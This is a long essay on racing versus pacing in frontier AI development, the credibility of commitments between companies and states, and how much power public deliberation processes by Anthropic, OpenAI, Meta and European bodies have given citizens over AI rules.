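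Coordination needs a penalty for racing. If every company that races loses 2, racing yields 3 against companies that pace and 1 against companies that race, so pacing becomes the better choice once *p* is above 50 percent. If inspectors catch only half the cheats, the penalty has to be 4 to have the same effect. Courts can impose such penalties on companies, but states mostly have to rely on trade sanctions or the threat to start racing again. That threat is useless if cheating successfully once would put a state permanently ahead.

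Which game the companies are playing depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose the company that races alone has some chance of causing a disaster that leaves it with 0 instead of 5. If that chance is above 20 percent, the average payoff from racing alone falls below 4, and the prisoner's dilemma turns back into a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang assume roughly this when they write that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Other people think mostly about the prize. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). One rival can therefore be playing a stag hunt while the other is playing a prisoner's dilemma. Convincing evidence of danger might help rivals coordinate more than a witness could.

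Companies' promises to slow down don't show which game they are playing either. Within hours of Amodei's September call to slow down, Altman agreed and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". In the stag hunt above, a company that means to race gains nothing by lying, because it gets 3 whatever its rivals do. In the prisoner's dilemma, it wants its rivals to pace, so it has a reason to promise that it will too. The game theorist Robert Aumann made a similar point in 1990. A company that lets evaluators in gives better evidence than one that agrees on social media, because evaluators might catch it cheating.

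### Would rivals believe an assembly?

People chosen by lottery have some advantages as witnesses. Few have a stake in any AI company, nobody knows in advance whom to bribe, and they serve only until the work is over. But they cannot inspect a training run themselves, so they would have to rely on technical evaluators to detect cheating. Their main role would be to judge what the evaluators found.

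*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests two tasks that fit this strength. An assembly could set limits in advance within which officials may act quickly in an emergency, and it could review afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. For pacing, members could decide beforehand what would count as a breach, such as a large training run that evaluators had not seen. If a company then claimed its breach was an accident, an assembly could judge whether to accept the excuse.

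Rival states have verified agreements before without a democratic body as a witness. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, and each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases, so neither had to trust a third party. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, is a third party, but it answers to governments and not to the public. AI is harder to inspect than missiles because people can copy a model in minutes, though the data centres that train the largest models are difficult to hide. This history suggests that assurance between states depends mostly on access for competent inspectors. If Beijing kept evaluators out of its data centres, a democratic assembly would have no evidence to assess.

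Ovadya and colleagues make the broader claim that democratic processes can help rivals by signaling good intentions, finding common ground, showing that a deal would leave nobody worse off, and revealing differences between what the public wants and what its leaders do. The last seems the most promising for an international assembly. If American and Chinese members heard the same evidence and supported the same limits, both governments would find it harder to claim that the other country's people wanted a race. But Ovadya and colleagues only list possible effects, and give no example of an assembly slowing a race between rivals. They also think that a process with real power needs an authority that can bind itself to the result and a public that knows about the process and accepts it, but no global assembly has either.

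The nearest precedent is a 2021 climate assembly, for which organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery. The members deliberated online and presented a declaration at the COP26 summit in Glasgow. The assembly showed that such a group can work together across languages and time zones, but governments had not promised to follow its advice. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope for an institution that would involve and educate millions of people. They note that one was being set up, though it would deal with the climate first. A cheaper option, listed in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), is to pay existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. That would be quicker than founding a new one, but an assembly run by a national government would be less convincing to that government's rivals.

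### Do democracies keep their promises?

Coordination between states also depends on whether governments do what they say. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who make a public threat and then back down face "audience costs", because voters punish them. Democratic leaders can lose their jobs this way, so their threats should be more believable than other leaders'. The same reasoning applies to a public promise to limit AI.

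This requires voters to notice the broken promise and care about it. They might in this case. Hendrix compares five American polls from 2026, with different wordings, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But Trump had not promised to slow down, and he rejected a slowdown despite these polls. Other research casts doubt on the general argument. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found in 2011 that leaders in crises usually avoid making such clear commitments. Jessica Weeks found in 2008 that many autocrats also face an audience of officials and officers who can remove them.

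Approval by a legislature gives other countries another reason to believe a democracy's promises. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president who wins them has shown that the treaty has support in both parties. The debate also lets other countries see what the Americans think they have agreed to. Reporters, courts and opposition parties make it harder for the government to cheat in secret afterwards. A Chinese official can learn far more about American AI companies from newspapers than an American official can learn about Chinese ones.

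The obvious weakness is that a newly elected government can abandon its predecessor's commitments. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again when Trump returned. It also agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 and withdrew from that agreement in 2018. The Senate had not approved either agreement, but Senate approval gives limited protection. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 votes to 5, yet the Trump administration withdrew in 2019 without asking it, after accusing Russia of cheating. In Tsebelis's terms, hardly any veto players could block the withdrawal, although many could have blocked the treaty.

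Studies of military alliances do not settle which effect is stronger. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to violate their alliance treaties. A year later Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued that democracies may be less reliable allies, partly because their policies change with their leaders.

The most credible promise a democracy could make about AI is probably an ordinary law. A president can withdraw from an agreement without Congress, but only Congress can repeal a statute that requires companies to get a licence before a large training run. A law is also more credible than a company's pledge, which the company can drop, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

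### "If we slow down, China wins"

The main objection blocking such a law is that only democracies would obey it. A law passed by Congress would bind American companies but leave Chinese ones free to catch up. In a paper on the competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. It adds that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not waste it.

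Amodei accepts this constraint on his own proposal. He thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Suppose the lead is 12 months, and American companies spend 18 months on work they could do in 12. If Chinese companies keep their speed, this uses up half the lead, and a second slowdown of the same size would use up the rest. American companies could therefore slow down in this way once or twice, but they could not continue unless China slowed down too.

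To make more room, Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. This would lengthen the lead, but it also makes the offer to cooperate less convincing. China's Global Times called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Even if that reading is unfair, each hunter in the stag hunt must believe that the others want to share the stag, and a country that asks its rival to slow down while restricting its access to chips will have trouble persuading it that they do.

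Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy, minerals and allies matter too. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

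These are good questions, but they are less persuasive if AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, because a small lead could then grow quickly. That possibility also makes racing more dangerous for the leader. The objection holds only if AI is powerful enough to make losing the race catastrophic but safe enough for the winner to avoid catastrophe.

The objection also depends on the assumption that a lead for American companies is a lead for democracy. This is true only if the American public can direct how the companies use that lead. An American victory that left a few executives in charge would protect Americans from the Chinese government without giving them much say over AI.

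Legislators can also write limits that do not expose their country to the 0 in the table. Congress could pass a law that takes effect only when China adopts similar limits and inspectors can check them. The Paris agreement used a similar trigger, coming into force only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined. Some precautions also put a country at little disadvantage in the race. Protecting models from theft makes it harder for China to catch up, and a company can still learn from a dangerous model that it keeps from the public.

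Some evidence suggests that China's position is not fixed. China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI's risks are "best addressed through international cooperation" (UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023)). In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" for AI. They included senior Chinese scientists such as Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Signing such statements requires little commitment, so these examples show only interest in an agreement.

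### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

International organisations have produced many rules and statements about AI. Tallberg and colleagues cite a count of 166 initiatives from 2015 to 2021, more than national authorities launched in the same period. But no single institution is in charge, and the public had little part in the main attempts in 2026 to slow the race.

Much of the pressure came from inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees at leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international slowdown, according to Landemore and Tang. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a title that echoes the name of the Pacing the Frontier website his essay links to, proposed three steps:

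- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company lets in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

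"Democratic" here describes the countries where the companies are based. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation, but none of his three steps includes such deliberation. The second step does need elected officials, since he wants government support for some forms of coordination that he says are legally difficult. The difficulty is presumably that rivals who agree to limit what they produce can break competition law.

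The governments were less enthusiastic than the companies. Eunews reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and that his adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. That permission doesn't solve the stag hunt, because each hunter needs assurance that the others will stay at their posts. China's foreign ministry warned that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI.

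Even so, the United States announced two weeks later, on 25 September, that it and China had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could provide a little assurance, since each side would learn about some of the other's accidents. But each government decides what to report, and neither legislature voted on the arrangement.

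On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It might make companies' behaviour easier to check, but it is voluntary, so a company could leave without breaking any law.

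By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. Congress would have to vote on such laws, which gives the public a larger part than any of the voluntary steps. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. In the meantime, he hopes that good practices at a leading company will spread to its rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that sets an example by staying ahead also induces others to race towards superintelligence.

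The United Nations has the widest membership. In 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI, similar to the one on climate change, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel could help rivals coordinate, because they may be less tempted to race alone if they agree on the danger. But Transformer expected American opposition to prevent such efforts from leading to concrete action. The public has no formal role in the Dialogue comparable to a citizens' assembly. After the Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for including citizens' deliberation in the next meeting.

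The last major effort of the year began in September, when Charles III invited AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten Dumfries House Principles. They followed "further confidential discussions", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), and do not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) quotes one principle, that "technical power confers no right to govern", and reports that no company has formally signed. The principle is a good one, but the people who agreed on it were mostly executives invited by a hereditary monarch.

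The King has one quality that Landemore and Tang want in a witness, which is that he is outside the AI race. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that Britain can convene such meetings partly because it is not one of the two countries leading the race (WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). That may be enough to bring rivals to a reception, but judging whether they keep their promises would also require evidence and a mandate, and the principles provide for neither.

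Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further and use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI that leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027, WSOC-TV reports. If only the leaders approve it, the next American president could drop it as easily as the Paris agreement. Votes in national legislatures would make it harder to abandon, at least where they turned its terms into domestic law. The summit is 11 months away, so several countries have time to hold citizens' assemblies as short as Ireland's on abortion before their leaders negotiate the limits.

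## How much power have public processes on AI been given?

Since 2022, AI companies and governments have asked thousands of people what AI systems should do. Almost none of these organisers promised in advance to do what people told them. Countries that want to hold a citizens' assembly on AI before the Manchester summit can learn from these examples.

### A scale from L0 to L5

Ovadya and colleagues created a scale for grading public processes, called the Democracy Levels. They modelled it on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, in which control passes in steps from the driver to the car. In the Democracy Levels, control passes from a unilateral authority to a democratic process. They illustrate the levels with rules on how far an AI system may persuade people.

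| Level | How the company gets its rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes them alone. |
| L1 | A public process makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes. |
| L2 | The process writes the rules, and they take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure it fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | The process writes the rules, and the company cannot veto them unless an agreed procedure finds them unworkable. |
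| L4 | A binding process also starts automatically, for example when the company is about to deploy a new model. |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when such processes start and how they work. |

The step from L1 to L2 matters because it changes who defines the terms. At L1, an assembly might recommend that chatbots "should not manipulate voters", and the company's lawyers would decide what counts as manipulation. At L2, the assembly decides what counts, and the company can reject that decision only in a way it announced before seeing the definition.

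A higher level is not always better. If the participants know little about the subject, giving them binding power commits the company to a badly made decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore propose three tests of whether a process is good enough for the power it has:

- Process quality: whether participants resemble the population, understand the subject and weigh reasons, and whether they produce something specific enough to act on. Lobbyists should not be able to manipulate the process, and outsiders should be able to follow it.
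- Delegation: whether the organisation has committed itself to the result, has made the process part of its normal work, and has a legal or technical way to bind itself.
- Trust: whether people know about the process, are willing to take part and accept the result, and whether watchdogs can hold the organisation to its promises.

The scale does not measure how important a decision is. A company could reach L3 by letting an assembly decide how cheerful its chatbot sounds, with no company veto, while keeping every release decision for itself. One organisation can also be at different levels for different decisions, so a level means little unless the decision it applies to is named.

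### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The constitution was a list of principles that the model would use to judge its own answers during training. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution.

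Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own but cannot reply to each other. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, or roughly 34 per person. The software found two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept statements that were popular in both. The organisers left out a statement that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, because it divided the groups. Anthropic's staff then merged similar statements and reworded them for training.

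Anthropic estimated that about half the ideas in the public's constitution matched its own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. But the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of stereotypes, including age, disability and religion. A typical question describes an old man and a young man and asks which of them struggled with his phone. The text does not say, so a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.

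Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. It is only one comparison, and a principle about impartiality would probably have reduced bias no matter who wrote it. But Anthropic's staff could have written more such principles and had not, so the result is still some evidence for the value of public input.

The model was for research, and customers never used it. But in 2024 Anthropic added one of the public's principles, on respecting the rights of people with disabilities, to the constitution for the models it sold. Ovadya and colleagues place the project at L1. They say the project could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, change and reject statements, and L3 if Anthropic had also promised to adopt the result.

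In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small team at the company wrote it with input from Claude and a few outside experts, and did not consult the tens of millions of people who talk to the model. She says the public had less power over this constitution than over the experimental one of 2023, and she places the process at L0.

Anthropic later reached far more people than it had in 2023. Landemore reports that during a single week in 2025, almost 81,000 people who use Claude answered an AI interviewer's questions about their use of AI and their hopes for it. They lived in 159 countries and spoke 70 languages between them. The interviews may well have taught the company a lot, but they were a very large survey, not a democratic process in the sense used here. They left out everyone who does not use Claude, and the users spoke to an AI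 system one at a time without deciding anything together.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began by paying others to develop ways to involve the public in setting rules for AI, offering ten grants of $100,000 each in May 2023. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for them. One of the winners, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about an abortion. It asked about the values behind their answers, then asked other participants which values were wiser. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought the result was fair even if their own value did not come out on top.

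When OpenAI announced the grants, it said the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for now. The grants produced prototypes but did not change OpenAI's rules, so they barely reach L1. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

In 2025 OpenAI went further and consulted people about its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains the method. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, all without reading the Model Spec.

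OpenAI also had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, as seems likely, random rankings would have agreed with the model half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the model on data about human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than the content of the Model Spec.

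OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposals for new wording in two ways. In one, an AI model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes by hand. The researcher was slower but noticed more. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. The participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have approved.

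LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or to allow political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI explains that participants judged single answers and did not have to consider wider effects, such as whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate voters on a large scale.

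This is a good reason to reject the proposal, but OpenAI designed the study that way. People who see one polite request for a campaign message aimed at young parents have little reason to object to it. If they had spent a day hearing what happens when a campaign sends a million such messages, they might have agreed with OpenAI, or given reasons against its view that its staff had not considered. The consultation belongs at L1, and its weakness is a reason not to give that particular process more power.

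OpenAI's public statements have become more ambitious since then. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to "ensure that key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes" and "not just made by AI labs". He does not say which decisions or processes he means, and the word "just" would allow the labs to keep final authority. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* says it is unclear how this would work while AI labs spend millions of dollars on political lobbying.

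Two other OpenAI statements support public input but do not commit the company to following it. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026) lists the public among the groups that should shape the future of AI, along with governments, researchers, workers and others. *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions that the company is investing in public feedback and gives the 2025 consultation as its example.

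### Meta's forums and its Oversight Board

Meta has run the largest deliberations of any AI company. In 2022 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a Community Forum about harassment in virtual reality. Landemore reports that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed the issue online in small groups.

A forum on AI chatbots followed in 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Like "America in One Room", it was a deliberative poll. Majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Another forum on AI in 2024 included people from India and Nigeria.

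These forums had a better process than the other companies' exercises, because participants could learn about the subject and talk to each other, but they did no better on delegation. Ovadya and colleagues put them at L1, since they only informed Meta's policies and product decisions. The conclusions also suited Meta, which wanted to sell human-like chatbots and could easily add a notice saying that they were AI. The forums therefore provide little evidence of how Meta would respond if the public reached conclusions it disliked.

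Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company, but its members are about 20 lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians rather than a cross-section of the public. They review Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and Meta has to carry out their rulings on those posts unless that would break the law. Facebook, as Meta was then called, chose the first chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. It funded the board through a trust whose money it could not simply take back. The board overturned the company's decision in four of its first five rulings, in January 2021.

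Ovadya and colleagues place these rulings at L4, but they place the board's general policy advice at L1 because Meta can reject it. They also note that the board was not designed to represent the public. Its L4 grade shows how much power Meta gave away, but that power went to experts whom users did not choose.

A case from February 2024 shows how the board's binding and advisory roles can interact. Someone had edited a real video of President Biden to make him appear to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. Meta had left it up because its rule on manipulated videos covered only those that used AI to make people appear to say things they had not said. The board agreed that the video did not break the rule, but called the rule incoherent and recommended labelling such material more widely. Meta did not have to follow that advice, but in April it announced much broader labels for AI-generated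 content.

The board's advice probably carried more weight because it came with a public ruling that Meta had to answer. But Meta still controls the rules that the board applies. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. Meta had given the board power over individual posts, but not over a policy change affecting millions of them.

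### Assemblies that public bodies and campaigners held

Governments have more authority to bind people than companies do, but their assemblies on AI have also been advisory. Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI between February and April 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. About 60 people chosen by lot met in Brussels over three weekends. Their report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, has nine key messages. The panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, saw great promise in using it for science, and considered deepfakes a serious risk to democracy. They also discussed AI's ecological footprint and the power of the companies that make it.

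The panel met too late to influence the EU's AI Act, the most important law on its subject, though it could still influence later policy. The EU's governments and parliament had agreed on the Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, between the panel's first and second weekends.

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the people who volunteered for an online assembly. They discussed how to deal with harmful content such as fraudulent adverts, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Participants supported making platforms responsible for verifying their advertisers' identities, and in July parliament passed a law against fraud that required large platforms to do this. The law might have passed anyway, because fraudulent adverts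 were very unpopular. The assembly was also at L1, since parliament was free to ignore it, but the government consulted people before the decision had been made.

Campaigners organised a small citizens' panel in the United Kingdom at the time of the Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) sets out the panel's recommendations, including something like an aircraft's flight recorder for AI models, which would protect companies' secrets but could be opened when things went wrong. The members also asked for the panel to continue, pointing out that society already trusts citizens on juries with life-changing decisions. The panel is hard to place on the scale because no company or ministry had agreed even to consider its advice.

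The most recent large exercise is the European Citizens' Panel of autumn 2026, which the European Commission convened on "democratic resilience". The Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe* reports that recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places in all 27 member states, and interested residents entered a lottery for 150 seats. Portfolio's *Brüsszel a demokrácia védelméről kérdezett, az európaiak az üres lakásokat is megadóztatnák* (2026) adds that the organisers reserved a third of the seats for people aged 16 to 29, so the panel's votes would be a poor guide to how all Europeans would vote.

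Members of the European Citizens' Panel on democratic resilience met in Brussels in September, online in October and in Brussels again in November. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports that they produced 23 recommendations and lists AI among the main topics of discussion, along with political transparency, safe social media and preparing for crises. Organisers also held more than 500 local events and collected suggestions online, according to The Brussels Times.

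The members took up subjects that a Commission official might not have expected. Portfolio, whose reporter attended the last weekend, describes how they moved from democracy to housing, arguing that people who struggle to keep their homes have little energy left for public life. They suggested taxing empty homes and limiting how many homes one person or company may own. They also voted separately on whether to call irregular migration a threat to democracy. The majority voted against this, and a footnote in the final document records the disagreement.

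According to The Brussels Times, the Commission says the recommendations will "inform" its work. iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* states that handing over recommendations does not create new rules. The panel is therefore at L1 as well. It ended less than a month ago, so it is too early to know what the Commission will do with the results.

### Market research or cover?

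Critics accuse companies of using these exercises to learn what customers want. They also accuse companies and governments of using them to make existing decisions look democratic.

The Odyssean Institute accuses OpenAI of using its grants for market research. It argues that OpenAI asked how systems like its own could improve democracy, when it should have asked how to develop those systems democratically. Meanwhile, the company kept making its main release decisions to grow fast and earn money. The institute also criticises Anthropic's project because the public's constitution affected only part of one stage of training, and participants had to accept everything else about the model. It thinks participants had too little information, and quotes statements such as "AI should be more convenient".

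The statements are weaker evidence than the institute suggests. Anyone who collects more than a thousand suggestions will get some vague ones, and the voting was meant to filter them out. Another statement the institute quotes, that AI should "say when it doesn't know", is a sensible rule. But the broader complaint is fair, because people who only vote on short statements cannot find out that a vague one needs more work.

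A public consultation can use the same questionnaire as market research, but its organiser owes people more after they answer. A car maker that learns most customers want a bigger boot wrongs nobody if it decides not to build one. If a company says that the public will help decide how an AI system behaves, people can reasonably expect it to follow their conclusions or explain why it did not. Anthropic's 81,000 interviews were close to market research, which is acceptable as long as nobody presents them as consent.

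In its consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI published its data, described its method's weaknesses in unusual detail and gave reasons when it rejected proposals, but it kept every decision for itself. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, describes this pattern in the organisation's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. She says that the labs choose the questions, often leaving out key ones such as whether to build the systems at all, and that the public's answers do not bind them. She also criticises narrow samples, online-only formats and the exclusion of people who know little about AI. She asks whether an exercise that a company commissions about itself can ever provide real oversight, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

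In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) accuse public bodies of "citizenwashing", which they define as creating the illusion of acting for a representative group of citizens while ruling out serious consideration of what the citizens say. They observed the Belgian panel on AI and a 2023 Commission panel on virtual worlds, and examined how organisers framed the subject and ran the sessions, and what the panels produced. In both panels, organisers demonstrated the technology in displays that resembled a trade show, and also used it in the sessions. The virtual worlds panel held one session in a virtual world, and some groups in the AI panel tried automatic transcription, which did not work.

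People who have just watched impressive demonstrations of a technology are more likely to ask how Europe can get more of it than whether it should. Petit and Oleart report that both panels' conclusions largely matched existing EU policy, including more investment in new technology and partnerships with private companies. They add that lobbying by large technology companies had shaped that policy.

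They accept that citizens may agree with a policy without anyone having manipulated them. The match between the conclusions and the policy therefore does not by itself prove citizenwashing. The timing of the AI Act is stronger evidence that the Belgian panel had little to decide. But organisers do not seem to have controlled every conclusion of a panel that wants to tax empty homes. The Commission may find it easier to let citizens speak freely when it has not promised to act on what they say.

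### Practice for something stronger?

The main reply to these critics is that people must learn to run democratic processes on AI before they can safely make them binding. Ovadya and colleagues say that organisations, the public and the firms that run such processes all need to build "democratic muscle", and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They would compare an exercise with what came before it and with the practice of similar organisations, rather than with an ideal. Chwalisz, despite her doubts about the labs' experiments, also calls them building blocks.

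The company exercises give this reply some support. Turning a thousand people's opinions into rules for a model is difficult, and nobody had a reliable method for it in 2023. If Anthropic had promised to adopt every popular statement word for word, it might have had to train a model to be "more convenient". In OpenAI's experiment, the automated method missed things a human noticed, and it is useful to know this before using such a method to make binding rules.

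Ireland also offers a precedent. In 2011 a group of academics ran a pilot assembly called We the Citizens, which had no official power. The government then set up a convention on the constitution, whose members recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, and voters approved it in a referendum in 2015. The assembly on abortion followed a year later. By then, politicians had seen that an assembly could handle a divisive subject, and civil servants had learned how to run one. The assemblies remained advisory, but people had become familiar with how their reports could lead to a binding vote.

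The European Union's record is less encouraging. Petit and Oleart count six of the Commission's new panels between 2022 and 2025, but the panel of autumn 2026 could still only advise. Practice alone has not moved the panels beyond L1. Petit and Oleart suspect that the Commission wants to make them a permanent way to gain legitimacy for its existing plans.

Some of the people who make the reply also have an interest in it. Petit and Oleart point out that firms that run assemblies have lobbied for more of them. Ovadya and colleagues include people who work at such organisations and at Meta. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence that advisory exercises lead to something more. They do not make the argument wrong, and people who have run assemblies know more than most about what can go wrong in them.

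Surveys of trust would not provide that evidence, because an honest exercise and skilful citizenwashing could both leave the public more satisfied with the organiser.

What an organiser does when the public disagrees with it is better evidence of the public's power than the share of proposals it accepts. Suppose an assembly makes 20 proposals to a company that already favoured 14 of them. If the company adopts only those 14, it can truthfully say that it accepted 70 percent of the public's proposals, though the assembly changed nothing. If it adopts 11 of the proposals it favoured and 3 that it opposed, the share is the same, but the assembly has had some influence. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if they know what the company wanted beforehand. A company could write down its own answers to the assembly's questions before the assembly starts, leave them with an auditor and publish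 them with the result.

OpenAI sorts the changes it considered into clarifications, which make the Model Spec's wording fit its existing principles better, and changes to the principles themselves. A list of how many proposals of each kind it received and adopted, updated after every consultation, would show whether the public is changing OpenAI's principles or only the wording. The list should also record each rule's level in the document's hierarchy, because OpenAI has said it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top.

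If advisory exercises build capacity, an organisation that runs them should gradually give the public more power over the same kind of decision. Anthropic seems to have done the opposite with its constitution between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI made modest progress, moving from funding prototypes to holding a consultation that affected its own rules.

A company that has learned from its experiments could test an L2 process on something small. OpenAI could ask a representative group to spend several weekends on the Model Spec's rules about political content, including messages tailored to particular voters. It would promise to follow the group's rules for two years unless a named committee vetoed them within 60 days and published its reasons. Participants would see the final wording and vote on it, which would fix one of the weaknesses OpenAI identified in 2025. The risk to the company would be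 small, because it would keep a veto and the rules would expire. Companies that still refuse even this after years of consultations probably have some reason other than lack of practice.

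## May the public decide that some AI should not be built?

When OpenAI consulted people on its Model Spec, they ranked four chatbot answers but could not say that the chatbot should not exist. Similarly, a county might ask its residents which of three routes a new motorway should take. Residents who want no motorway can pick the least bad route or stay at home, and either way the county can announce that most participants preferred the northern route. The county has learned something useful about routes, but the residents have not agreed to a motorway.

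Even people who want the public to have more influence often treat the arrival of advanced AI as settled. Rose, who wants the public to help set priorities for AI, asks how to navigate the technology's "inevitable rise". In 2023, Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* complained that people discussed how to control a superhuman system but never whether they wanted one. That has begun to change. Common Dreams reports that after the midterm elections of November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged his industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) is inevitable. He did not promise that Meta would slow down.

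### Lovely's argument

Lovely objected in Obsolete in November 2026 that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology. The objection starts from Amodei's own claims. Amodei has described AI as a substitute for human labour in general, not just for particular jobs, and expects it to transform society. If Amodei is right, choosing a chatbot's principles matters much less than choosing to build a replacement for human workers. Companies have consulted the public only about the principles.

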